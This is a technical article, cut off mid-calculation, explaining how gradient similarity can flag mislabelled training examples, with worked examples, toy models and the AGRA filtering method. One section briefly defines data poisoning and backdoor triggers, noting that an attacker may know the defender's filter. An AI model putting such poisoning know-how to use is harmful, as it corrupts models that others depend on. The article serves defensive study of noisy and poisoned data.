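# Gradient similarity as a test of which training examples to trust

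## Training examples, gradients and kinds of corruption

Gradient similarity is a way to decide which training examples a machine-learning model should learn from when some of them are wrong. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, learns from inputs such as images or reviews, each paired with a label that names its class. The labels come from crowdworkers, from the text around a picture on a web page, or from experts judging hard cases, and many of them are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives reported shares of corrupted labels in real datasets ranging from 8.0% to 38.5%. A large neural network has enough parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, which makes it less accurate on new inputs. Rechecking every label by hand is rarely affordable,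 so it would help if training itself provided some evidence of which labels are wrong.

Suppose a film review that calls its subject dull and overlong is labelled "positive" by mistake, and the training set also contains fifty similar reviews correctly labelled "negative". Training on any of the fifty weakens the link between words like "dull" and the positive class, while training on the mislabelled review strengthens it. The review's text and label each look ordinary on their own, but the review changes the parameters in a direction that opposes the changes from similar reviews.

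### Loss, gradient and update

To compare such changes, we have to write them as vectors. For each input, the model outputs a probability for every class. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

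The per-example gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one example's loss with respect to the model's parameters. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that example rises as one parameter rises, so training moves the parameters against the gradient. In practice it does so for a batch of examples at once. With parameters θ, a batch of b examples, per-example gradients gᵢ and a small step size η (the learning rate), one step of gradient descent is

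θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b.

Each training step uses only the average gradient of the batch. When two examples have opposed gradients, the gradients partly cancel, and the average doesn't show the conflict. Detecting it requires looking at the individual gradients.

### Three ways of comparing two gradients

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the model takes one small step on example i alone, the loss on example j changes by roughly −η times the dot product gᵢ·gⱼ. A positive dot product therefore means that learning from i also helps with j, and a negative one means that it hurts. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, define similarity between inputs in much this way, by how far a parameter change that shifts the output for one input also shifts the output for another.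 However, they deliberately use gradients of the model's output rather than of the loss. They argue that late in training on noisy labels, what remains of the loss gradient is mostly label noise that the network could not fit, and it points in random directions. The stage of training therefore matters for any method that compares loss gradients.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors, so a small value means they are similar. The table compares five gradients with the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5.

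| Gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| (6, 8) | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | 10 |
| (20, −10) | 20 | 0.18 | 22.0 |

The last row shows a problem with the dot product. That gradient is nearly perpendicular to (3, 4), but it is so long that its dot product is eight times that of (0.3, 0.4), which points in exactly the same direction as (3, 4). Euclidean distance can also mislead, because any very short gradient is fairly near to every other gradient. For example, (−0.3, −0.4) points the opposite way from (3, 4) but is only 5.5 away from it.

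Gradient length affects similarity comparisons in real networks. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) took test inputs from six image, text and table datasets, found the most similar training example to each, and checked whether it belonged to the class that the model had predicted. It did 99.6% of the time on average when they measured similarity by the cosine of the gradients, and 70.1% when they used the dot product. The dot product did worse because it repeatedly ranked a few training examples with very long gradients as the most similar, whatever the class of the test input.

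Cosine similarity discards the length of gradients, which can help with finding wrong labels, a different task from explaining a prediction. In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) found that mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients. On a dataset of sentence pairs in which they had changed 20% of the labels, cosine similarity did worse than the class-by-class versions of the other measures when they inspected the most suspicious 15% of examples or more. They suggest normalising only the trusted example's gradient, so that the length of the suspect's gradient still counts, but they did not test this.

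### The last-layer formula

A modern network has millions or billions of parameters, and the gradient for each example has one entry per parameter. Most methods therefore use only the last layer's gradient, which has a simple form.

Write h for the feature vector, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W to get one score per class, a = Wh, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Write y for the label as a vector with 1 in the place of the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. For labelled class k the cross-entropy loss is then

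ℓ = −a_k + log(exp a₁ + … + exp a_C).

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to the score of class c gives p_c, and the term −a_k subtracts 1 when c = k. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is therefore p − y, the model's probabilities minus the one-hot label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, derives the same result. Each score is a weighted sum of features, so by the chain rule the derivative for the weight that joins feature m to class c is (p_c − y_c) · h_m. The last-layer gradient is the matrix of these products, which is the outer product of the error p − y and the feature vector h.

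To take the dot product of two such gradients, multiply matching entries and sum over all classes and all features. The sum splits into two factors:

gᵢ·gⱼ = [(pᵢ − yᵢ)·(pⱼ − yⱼ)] × [hᵢ·hⱼ].

The dot product of two examples' gradients is the agreement between their errors times the similarity of their features. Nguyen and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their loss and so get y − p instead of p − y, but the dot product is the same either way. The cosine of the gradients is also the cosine of the errors times the cosine of the features.

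Four film reviews show how the signs work. The classes are negative and positive, in that order. Review A has features (2, 0) and the correct label "negative". Review B has similar features, (2, 1), and is also correctly labeled "negative". Review C, with features (2, −1), is just as negative in tone but is labeled "positive". Review D has features (0, 2), which have nothing in common with A's, and is correctly labeled "positive". Suppose the model currently gives A, B and C a 0.7 probability of being negative, and D a 0.5 probability.

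A and B both have error (−0.3, 0.3). The dot product of their errors is 0.18 and their feature factor is 4, so the dot product of their gradients is 0.72. The gradients agree because A and B have the same class and similar features. C has error (0.7, −0.7) because the model favors the correct class but the label is wrong. The dot product of its error with A's is −0.42 and the feature factor is again 4, so the gradient dot product is −1.68. D's error also opposes A's, with a dot product of −0.30, but their feature factor is 0. The gradient dot product is therefore 0, and a step on D doesn't change A's last-layer scores.

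The cosine between the gradients of A and B is 0.89, and between those of A and C it is −0.89. This reflects the conflict between A and C but not the lengths of the gradients, and C's is more than twice as long as B's. In a batch of A, B and C, the two correctly labeled reviews each contribute −0.6 to the gradient of the weight between the first feature and "negative", while the mislabeled C contributes +1.4. The sum is +0.2, so gradient descent lowers a weight that it should raise.

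With more classes, the error factor for two examples with different labels gets smaller relative to the factor for two with the same label. Nguyen and colleagues consider a model that gives each example's labelled class the same high probability α and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. For C classes, the error factor is (1 − α)² · C/(C − 1) when the labels match and −(1 − α)² · C/(C − 1)² when they differ. At ten classes and α = 0.9, these are 0.011 and −0.0012. With two classes, the factors are equal in size. Yet on IMDb film reviews, a two-class dataset, they found that the dot products of correct pairs from opposite classes have a sharp peak at zero, while those of same-class pairs are almost always positive. The number of classes cannot explain that peak, so much of it must come from the features.

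### What the cheap version leaves out

The main reason to stop at the last layer is to save computation and memory. Both p and h are available once the input has gone through the network, so, as *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) notes, the last-layer gradient takes hardly more computation than that forward pass. The full gradient also needs a backward pass through every layer and separate storage for each example's result.

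Some work also argues that the last layer carries much of the signal. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) sought to speed up training by concentrating on examples with long gradients. They proved that the length of the full gradient is at most a constant times the length of the last-layer error. They argue that most of the variation in length comes from that error, because common ways of initialising and normalising networks even out the rest. Their score is more than ten times faster to compute than the true length, but it does not constrain direction. In *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec extend the idea to an upper bound on the distance between two gradients. Examples with similar errors therefore cannot have wildly different gradients, though examples with different errors may still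 have similar ones. The bound also drops the features and keeps only p − y, so a dull comedy and a dull war film with equal errors look identical. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues report that mislabelled examples still scatter in this smaller space, which is what their method needs. But the error is not enough for finer distinctions. When Hanawa and colleagues merged classes into two arbitrary groups and looked for a training example from the same original class, the error factor alone did no better than chance.

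In a network of fully connected layers, each layer's per-example gradient is again a product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back to it, as *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) sets out. The full dot product is therefore a sum of terms like the one above, one for each layer, and the last-layer formula keeps only the last of them. Two examples with unrelated final features may still have conflicting gradients in lower layers.

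Whether this matters in practice is not settled. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which last-layer scores did at least as well as scores from all layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found otherwise for language models. They put wrong labels into eight language-understanding tasks, scored each training example by how well its gradient matched those of validation examples, removed the worst 30% and retrained. On Mistral 7B, scores from the best layers, which were early and middle ones, led to accuracy 10 to 15% higher than scores from the worst, which was generally the final classification layer. Averaging scores across validation examples may partly explain the final layer's poor result. When votes were counted instead, with each validation example counting against the training examples it matched least, the final layer's dot-product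 score rose from twelfth place to first on the same model. On Llama-3.2 1B, no averaged score from any layer beat removing examples at random.

Comparing inputs instead of gradients is a shortcut that looks unsafe. *GradientSpace* (2025) reports that, in a test on 500 sentence pairs with the language model Llama 2-7B, the similarity of the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the text) hardly predicted the similarity of the gradients.

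### Kinds of corruption

How much this helps depends on how the examples were corrupted. Label noise means wrong labels that nobody chose in order to cause a particular model behaviour. In symmetric noise at rate τ, each label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and otherwise changes to one of the other classes with equal probability. With ten classes and a rate of 40%, 60% of dogs are still labelled as dogs and about 4.4% are given each of the nine wrong labels. Asymmetric noise favours particular wrong classes, so a dog is labelled as a cat more often than as a fish. In pair noise, the strictest form, the whole 40% are labelled as cats. According to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), this is harder to defend against because the wrong labels are visually plausible. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the individual input, so a blurred dog is more likely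 to be mislabelled than a sharp one. This is probably closest to how people mislabel things.

Someone defending against label noise does not know which labels are wrong, but she can estimate how many are by rechecking a sample, and she can measure the damage on a test set with verified labels. She can also assume that nobody is trying to get around her defence. If the noise is symmetric and there are ten classes, she also knows that the correct label remains the most common one in every class until the noise rate reaches 90%. With pair noise, this holds only until the rate reaches 50%, and she may not know which two classes are involved.

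Poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training examples to change what the model learns. The crudest kind flips labels, which a careful recheck can find. In poisoning with correct-looking labels, the attacker changes the inputs instead, and an honest checker would give the same labels, so rechecking them finds nothing. The defender does not know how many examples are bad, what behaviour the attacker wants, or even whether there is an attacker. The attacker, however, may know exactly how the defender filters the data.

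A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a rare phrase in a text. The poisoned training examples may have wrong labels or labels that look correct. The defender's verified test set contains no triggers, so she may not see the drop in accuracy that would prompt her to investigate.

For a method that compares gradients, the intent behind bad examples matters less than whether they push the model in a shared direction. Examples with asymmetric noise do this to some extent, even without an attacker, while those with symmetric noise mostly do not. Backdoor examples must do it, because together they have to teach the model a single association.

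### The small-loss rule

The usual, simpler alternative to comparing gradients is to trust the examples that the model already fits. Song and colleagues trace this small-loss rule to the observation that networks tend to learn simple, general patterns first and memorise the wrong labels only later. A high loss early in training is therefore a reason to suspect an example's label. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the rule as widely adopted, and it requires no computation beyond the forward pass.

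In terms of the last-layer formula, the rule depends on the size of the error but not its direction. With two classes, the loss determines the length of p − y exactly, because both depend only on the probability of the labelled class. For whole networks, the link between loss and gradient length is only approximate. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) found that examples with long gradients also had high loss, though on one text dataset some examples with high loss had very short gradients. Among the four reviews above, A and B have a loss of 0.36, D 0.69 and C 1.20. A defender who drops the review with the highest loss removes C, which has the wrong label. If she drops the two with the highest loss, she also removes D, which is correctly labelled but which the model has not learned about yet.

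Keeping only low-loss examples works well when the noise is symmetric and moderate. In image experiments, *XMix* (2026) found that low loss alone recovers most of the correct examples at the lower noise levels, but leaves only a handful in some classes when 92% to 98% of labels are corrupt. Song and colleagues expect trouble with asymmetric noise, because the losses of right and wrong examples then overlap. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) measured that overlap for a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a pre-trained image network whose weights stayed fixed. The overlap ranged from 53% to 61%, and was highest under 40% asymmetric noise, with errors such as melanomas labelled as ordinary moles. The method can also fail on rare classes. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*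 (2025) found two minority classes in which correct examples had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones, so keeping the low-loss examples would throw out the rare diagnoses and retain many of the mistakes.

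## Why correctly labelled examples push a model the same way

Comparing gradients uses the direction of an example's error, which the small-loss rule ignores. The extra computation is justified only if correctly labelled examples have a direction in common and mislabelled ones do not. Whether this holds depends on how similar the inputs are, how many labels are wrong and how far training has gone. A small calculation shows when it fails.

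### How a step on one example affects the others

Recall that a step on example i alone changes the loss on example j by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which leaves out terms in η², so it is reliable only for small steps. For a step on m examples together, let G be the sum of their gradients. The total loss then changes by about

−η G·G = −η Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ,

where the double sum runs over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. If the gradients all have length L and are perpendicular to one another, only the m self-pairs contribute, and the loss falls by ηmL². If the gradients are identical, it falls by ηm²L². With a thousand examples, that is a thousand times the progress at the same step size.

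In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) based a hypothesis about learning on the sum of the examples' gradients. Similar examples have similar gradients, which add up in the directions they share. The parameters move furthest along those directions, so training favours changes that lower the loss on many examples at once. He offered this to explain why a large network that can fit completely random labels usually finds a solution that also works on new inputs when the labels are real. On his account, gradient descent uses common patterns where they exist and otherwise fits the examples one by one.

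Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, fit a linear model with six weights to four examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share the sixth feature. Up to a common factor, the descent directions are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1), so the weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as the weight on each example's own feature. If we delete one example, the average update to the shared weight stays the same, but the weight on the deleted example's own feature stops moving. The shared part of an update tends to carry over to new inputs because it hardly depends on which examples were in the training set.

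To measure the effect in real networks, they divide the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients, then multiply by the number of examples. The result, called coherence, is 1 when the gradients are perpendicular and equals the number of examples when they are identical. It is roughly the number of examples that a step on a typical example helps, including that example itself. In the six-weight case it is 2.5. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photographs of ImageNet, and again on a copy with the photographs replaced by random pixels. In samples of 50,000 examples, coherence on the real images was around 20 while the loss was falling, and peaked at about 40. On random pixels it usually stayed below 5.

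The contrast did not hold in AlexNet, an older network, where the figure for random pixels also reached 40. The gradients were close to perpendicular in the first layer, as the hypothesis predicts, but in the top layers they agreed about as much as they did for real images. Chatterjee and Zielinski think that the lower layers memorised the examples, which let the layers above treat them all alike. If so, gradients can agree in the top layers, where the methods that need less computation measure agreement, even when the lower layers are purely memorising.

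They also collected 500,000 ImageNet pictures that the network reliably learned early and 500,000 that it learned late. The early ones had clearly higher coherence. But when they trained the network on a single picture at a time, it fitted pictures from both sets about equally fast. So a picture seems to be easy because many others resemble it, which suggests that gradient similarity may have trouble with pictures that are correctly labelled but unusual.

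### Clipping the directions that few examples share

If only shared directions carry over to new inputs, suppressing the unshared ones should keep a network from memorising wrong labels while still letting it learn the right ones. Chatterjee tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. He shuffled the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples. About one shuffled label in ten is right by chance, so the five versions had 100, 77.5, 55, 32.5 and 10% correct labels.

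Under ordinary training, a network with one hidden layer reached 100% training accuracy on all five versions, so it memorised every wrong label. It took longer with more noise, and it learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the mislabelled ones.

Winsorized gradient descent changes only how the gradients are combined. For each parameter, it replaces the highest c% and lowest c% of the partial derivatives in the batch with the nearest remaining value. In a batch of 100 with c = 2, the third highest value replaces the two highest, and the third lowest replaces the two lowest. The maximum setting, c = 50, leaves only the median for each parameter. In the six-weight case the median update is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the model learns only the shared feature.

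Chatterjee trained a smaller network, with three hidden layers, at c = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. When c was above 1, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels. With 25% noise, it stayed at or below 77.5%. The gap between training and test accuracy also grew more slowly at higher values of c. However, training accuracy could fall short of the share of correct labels, and under heavy clipping both training and test accuracy peaked and then declined. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the batch size. A batch of 100 contains about ten examples of each digit, so clipping the eight highest and eight lowest values can erase a pattern that eight of those examples share.

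A training accuracy that stops at the share of correct labels suggests that the network learned only those labels, but it could also have learned a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski checked this directly in a larger experiment on ImageNet. Clipping needs a separate gradient for every example, which would take too much computation at that scale, so they averaged the gradients within groups of 256 images and took the coordinate-wise median of three such averages.

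On the real images, the gap between training and test accuracy was 43.34 percentage points with the median and 47.15 with the ordinary average. The difference was far larger when half the training images were replaced with random noise, with gaps of 25.90 and 77.13 points. The median-trained network learned the real half well but not the noise, while ordinary training fitted both. When every image was noise, the median-trained network learned nothing.

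Images of pure noise are about the easiest kind of corruption to suppress because they have nothing in common, whereas mislabelled photographs still contain real features. For ImageNet with random labels on half the images, Chatterjee and Zielinski report results only for ordinary training, without suppression. The correctly labelled images had higher coherence, and the network learned them much faster. There is some evidence that suppression also works on mislabelled photographs. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 extension by Zielinski and colleagues that greatly reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under heavy label noise, without computing per-example gradients.

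### The two-class toy model

These experiments show that correct examples tend to agree, but not how many wrong labels it takes to reverse the result. For that, a model with two classes is enough. Let each input be

x = sμ + ε.

Here s is the true class, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fixed vector μ carries the class signal, and ε is random noise that varies between examples, averages to zero and is independent of the class. The label y equals s when it is correct and −s when it is wrong.

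The classifier is logistic regression, with a single weight vector w and the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The gradient of this loss is −yx / (1 + exp(y w·x)). At w = 0 the denominator is 2 for every example, so the gradient is −½yx, and the descent direction is proportional to yx. Substituting the formula for x gives

- with a correct label, yx = μ + yε;
- with a wrong label, yx = −μ + yε.

Correct examples of both classes push the weights towards μ, and wrong examples of both classes push them towards −μ. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the average push is (1 − ρ)μ − ρμ = (1 − 2ρ)μ, plus a noise term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) derives the same average for a nearly identical model.

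With 10% of the labels wrong, the average gradient is 0.8μ. Correctly labelled examples have a positive expected dot product with it, and wrongly labelled examples have an equally large negative one. The average falls to 0.2μ with 40% wrong and to zero with 50% wrong. With 60% wrong it is −0.2μ, so the examples that agree with it tend to be the wrongly labelled ones. No other way of comparing gradients could fix this, because data with 60% of the labels flipped look exactly like data with 40% flipped and the class names exchanged. Only information from outside the data could distinguish the two.

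Even below one half, label noise makes the reference gradient less accurate. At 40% noise, the signal is a fifth of its original length. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes 25 times as many examples to get a reference gradient that points as accurately along μ as it would with clean labels.

With more than two classes, gradient descent can raise the score of the correct class even when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are K classes and the noise is symmetric, and take the inputs of one true class. At zero weights the model gives every class probability 1/K, so the average error p − y over these inputs is, for each class, 1/K minus that label's share. Gradient descent raises the scores of classes whose labels have a share above 1/K and lowers the scores of those with a smaller share. It therefore raises the score of the correct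 class when 1 − ρ > 1/K, or equivalently ρ < (K − 1)/K, which under symmetric noise means that the correct label is the most common one.

The same calculation gives the agreement of a single example. The entries of the average error add up to zero, so the dot product between the example's own error and the average error is the share of its label minus 1/K. The table gives the values for ten classes. Multiplying this dot product by the similarity of the features gives the dot product of the last-layer gradients.

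| Share of wrong labels | Share of the correct label | Share of each wrong label | Agreement of a correct example's error | Agreement of a wrong example's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 0.70 | −0.078 |
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 0.50 | −0.056 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 0.10 | −0.011 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 10.6% | −0.05 | 0.006 |

At 80% noise the signs are still right, but the difference between a correct and a wrong example is only a seventh of what it is at 20%. This fits the 2017 finding by Rolnick and colleagues, cited by Chatterjee, that networks learned from data where wrong labels greatly outnumbered right ones, provided there were enough right ones. The table holds only if the wrong labels are evenly spread. With pair noise, the limit falls to one half.

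### Why single gradients barely agree while averages clash

The gradients of two individual examples usually agree only very slightly. For example, a coherence of 20 in a sample of 50,000 images means that the average dot product of two gradients is about 0.0004 times their average squared length.

Suppose the signal μ in the toy model has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 10,000 dimensions. Each example's noise vector then has a length of about 10. Two correctly labelled examples have an expected cosine of only 0.01, with a standard deviation about as large. Roughly one such pair in six therefore has a negative dot product, so comparing examples in pairs would be close to useless.

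Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels. Averaging the gradients within each group keeps the signal and cancels most of the noise. The remaining noise has a length of about 0.1 in the average of the 9,000 correctly labelled examples and about 0.3 in the average of the 1,000 wrongly labelled ones. The two averages are therefore close to μ and −μ, and their cosine is −0.95.

Averaging also makes it possible to judge one example at a time. The dot product of an example's gradient with the average of all the others is 0.8 for a correct example and −0.8 for a wrong one, give or take 0.08 in both cases. The cosines are only about 0.1 and −0.1, because most of each gradient's length is noise. The sign alone separates correct examples from wrong ones almost perfectly, but a rule that kept only examples with a cosine above 0.5 would discard them all.

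Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, looked for this opposition in neural networks before training. For a network with one output, the gradient of the loss is the error times the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. Switching the label from one class to the other reverses the sign of the error but doesn't change the derivative, so the gradient points in the opposite direction. They proved that in very wide two-layer networks, the smaller the angle between two inputs, the smaller the angle between their output derivatives, and they found the same pattern in networks of up to five layers. Within one class, the mislabelled inputs are of the same kind as the correctly labelled ones, so the summed gradients of the two groups should point in nearly opposite directions. In their two-class experiments,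 the angle between these sums was close to 180 degrees.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples during training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set after changing 10% of the labels to a random wrong class. The network memorised the wrong labels between epochs 10 and 30 (an epoch is one pass through the data). For most of that period, the cosine similarity between the two groups' average gradients stayed below −0.75 in every layer.

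The cosine close to −1 between the gradients of the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same experiment, the mislabelled tenth of the data had a gradient about as long as that of the other nine tenths together, and the sum of the two was much shorter than either. Two vectors that nearly cancel must have a cosine close to −1, and gradient descent tends to drive the total gradient towards zero whatever the examples contain. The measurement at initialisation is better evidence that correct examples share a direction, because it was taken before training could cause any cancellation.

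### How the agreement fades during training

The toy model also explains why the two groups pull with near-equal strength. Suppose that at some point in training the model gives the true class probability q on every input. The error is then 1 − q on a correctly labelled example and q on a mislabelled one. If 10 of 100 examples are mislabelled, then at the start, when q is 0.5, the correct examples pull along μ with a total strength of 45 and the mislabelled ones pull back with 5. The totals are 27 and 7 when q reaches 0.7, and both are 9 when it reaches 0.9.

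In general, the two sides balance when q = 1 − ρ. At that point the average gradient has no component along μ, so agreement with it doesn't indicate whether a label is right. Only the noise in the individual inputs remains, and a model with enough parameters can use it to memorise the wrong labels one by one. Each mislabelled example now has nine times the error of a correct one, in line with the tenfold difference in gradient length that Maini and colleagues report.

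Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove this order of events for a linear classifier on two clusters, when the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples. Early in training, the update correlates well with the true separating direction, and the classifier improves even on the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, the errors on correctly labelled examples shrink and those on mislabelled ones grow, and the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label. The theorem allows any share of labels below 100% to be redrawn at random. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels are correct, so fewer than half of all labels are wrong, the same limit as before. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, they saw the same sequence in a deep network, which first predicted the true class of many mislabelled images and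 later their wrong labels.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network trained on idealised data fits all the correctly labelled examples before it fits any of the mislabelled ones. The gradient along the noise then overtakes the gradient along the signal, and the network memorises the mislabelled examples.

Chatterjee measured how much correct and wrong examples each contributed to the loss reduction at each step on MNIST, using a sample of 400 gradients and 600 weights. At 25% and 50% noise, the correct examples contributed more at first, and the wrong ones overtook them after a few steps. At 75% noise, the wrong examples contributed more throughout. This is compatible with the plurality rule, because the product of each example's gradient with itself adds to the loss reduction, so many wrong examples can contribute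 most of it without having any common direction.

Real training does not separate correct examples from wrong ones as neatly as the theorems do. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) found that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, the difficult ones more slowly, and that randomly labelled examples behave like extremely difficult ones. There may therefore be no point at which a network has learned all the correct examples and none of the wrong ones. The start of training is also less informative than in the toy model, whose features are fixed, because a real network has to learn its own. In the ResNet-50 experiment on real images, coherence began near 1, peaked within the first few epochs and returned to about 1 by the end.

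Baek and colleagues give a further reason not to rely too heavily on the linear model. They studied SAM, an optimiser that computes gradients at slightly shifted parameters and is unusually robust to label noise. In a linear model, SAM helps by slowing the decline in errors on examples already fitted, so the correct examples dominate for longer. They then tested how much of SAM's benefit in a deep network comes from this effect. On CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, the best test accuracy was 52.48% with ordinary training and 69.47% with SAM. Keeping only SAM's effect on the errors gave 54.13%, and keeping only its effect on the derivatives of the network's output gave 69.17%. The balance of errors evidently explains much less in a deep network than in the linear model.

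### The assumptions behind gradient agreement

Agreement with a reference gradient is a sign of a correct label under these assumptions:

1. Among inputs that the model treats as similar, the correct label is the commonest one. With two classes, fewer than half of the labels may be wrong. With K classes and symmetric noise, the share of wrong labels must be below (K − 1)/K.
2. The wrong labels are scattered, so that corrupted examples have no strong direction of their own.
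3. Each correct example resembles enough others for its gradient to have company. A rare but correct example can look as isolated as a mistake.
4. The reference gradient averages over enough examples to cancel the noise, and the example under test makes up very little of it. In the toy model with 10% wrong labels, a batch of 100 is too small if its average includes the tested example. The example's product with itself adds about 1 to the dot product, which is enough to turn a wrong label's −0.8 positive.
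5. The gradients in the reference have comparable lengths. A few very long ones can turn the average away from the direction that most examples share.
6. The comparison takes place after the model has learned features that relate examples of the same class, and before it has fitted the correct examples so well that their gradients nearly vanish.
7. The conflict between right and wrong labels appears in the layers whose gradients are compared. The AlexNet result shows that top layers can agree while lower ones memorise.

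## Testing each example against the gradient of other examples

If the gradients of correct examples share a direction, the simplest way to use this is to check each example just before training on it and leave it out when its gradient opposes the average of the others. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal* (Sedova, Zellinger and Roth, 2023) uses this test in a method called AGRA. The method needs no verified examples and no estimate of how many labels are wrong, and assumes only that the share of wrong labels isn't too high.

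### How AGRA works

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an update batch of M examples, as in ordinary training.
2. Draw a second batch of M examples independently from the same training set. The average gradient of this comparison batch is the reference gradient.
3. Compute the gradient of each example in the update batch and its cosine similarity with the reference gradient.
4. Keep the example if the cosine is positive. Drop it if the cosine is zero or negative.
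5. Update the parameters with the examples that remain.

The cosine and the dot product have the same sign, so the length of an example's gradient doesn't affect the decision. The lengths of the gradients in the comparison batch do, because a few long ones can dominate the average. AGRA keeps the examples on which a small gradient step would lower the comparison batch's loss, according to the first-order formula.

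The user can also name an alternative label, such as "not spam". AGRA then computes a second cosine, as if the example had that label, and trains on whichever label has the higher cosine. If neither cosine is positive, it drops the example. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, swapping the label reverses the direction of the gradient, so the two cosines are equal and opposite. AGRA therefore relabels a "spam" message that fails the test as "not spam", but drops a "not spam" message that fails, because it has no other label to try. When a correctly labelled spam message fails, relabelling makes its label wrong. This may be why relabelling never gave the best result on the two spam datasets where Sedova and colleagues tried it.

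AGRA decides at every step whether to use an example, because the example's usefulness depends on what the model already knows. The AGRA paper gives the example of "The movie was by no means great", wrongly labelled "positive". A model that knows nothing about sentiment can still learn from it that "great" is a positive word. Once the model has learned about negation, the same example does harm. Repeating the decision also limits the effect of rejecting a correct example by chance. If a correct example has a 13% chance of being rejected each time, the model still trains on it in about nine epochs out of ten, whereas a filter that ran once before training might exclude it permanently. *A Gradient-based Approach for Online Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) proposes a gradient-based selection rule for streaming data, where a filter cannot see the whole dataset in advance.

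One detail matters a good deal for text. Sedova and colleagues represent each text by its TF-IDF vector, which has one entry per word in the vocabulary. The entry is large if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the others, and most entries are zero. The classifier also has a bias for each class, a number that it adds to the score whatever the text contains. The derivative for the bias is p_c − y_c, with no feature in it. Including the biases would therefore change the dot product of two gradients from

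(pᵢ − yᵢ)·(pⱼ − yⱼ) × hᵢ·hⱼ

to

(pᵢ − yᵢ)·(pⱼ − yⱼ) × (hᵢ·hⱼ + 1).

If the feature vectors have length 1 and two comments share few words, hᵢ·hⱼ might be 0.05, and the biases would count twenty times as much as the words. The test would mostly measure whether the model currently predicts a label too seldom, regardless of the text. Sedova and colleagues noticed that the biases strongly influenced the similarity, so they left them out of the comparison.

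### How many comparison examples it takes

The toy model gives an idea of how often the test fails by chance. As before, the signal μ has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 10,000 dimensions, and the weights are at zero. If a share ρ of the m comparison examples has wrong labels, their average push is again (1 − 2ρ)μ, plus averaged noise with a standard deviation of 0.1/√m in each dimension. Its dot product with the push of a correct example has mean 1 − 2ρ and a variance with three parts:

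- the example's noise times the averaged noise, 10,000 × 0.1² × 0.1²/m = 1/m;
- the example's noise along the signal in the reference, 0.01 × (1 − 2ρ)²;
- the averaged noise along the signal in the example, 0.01/m.

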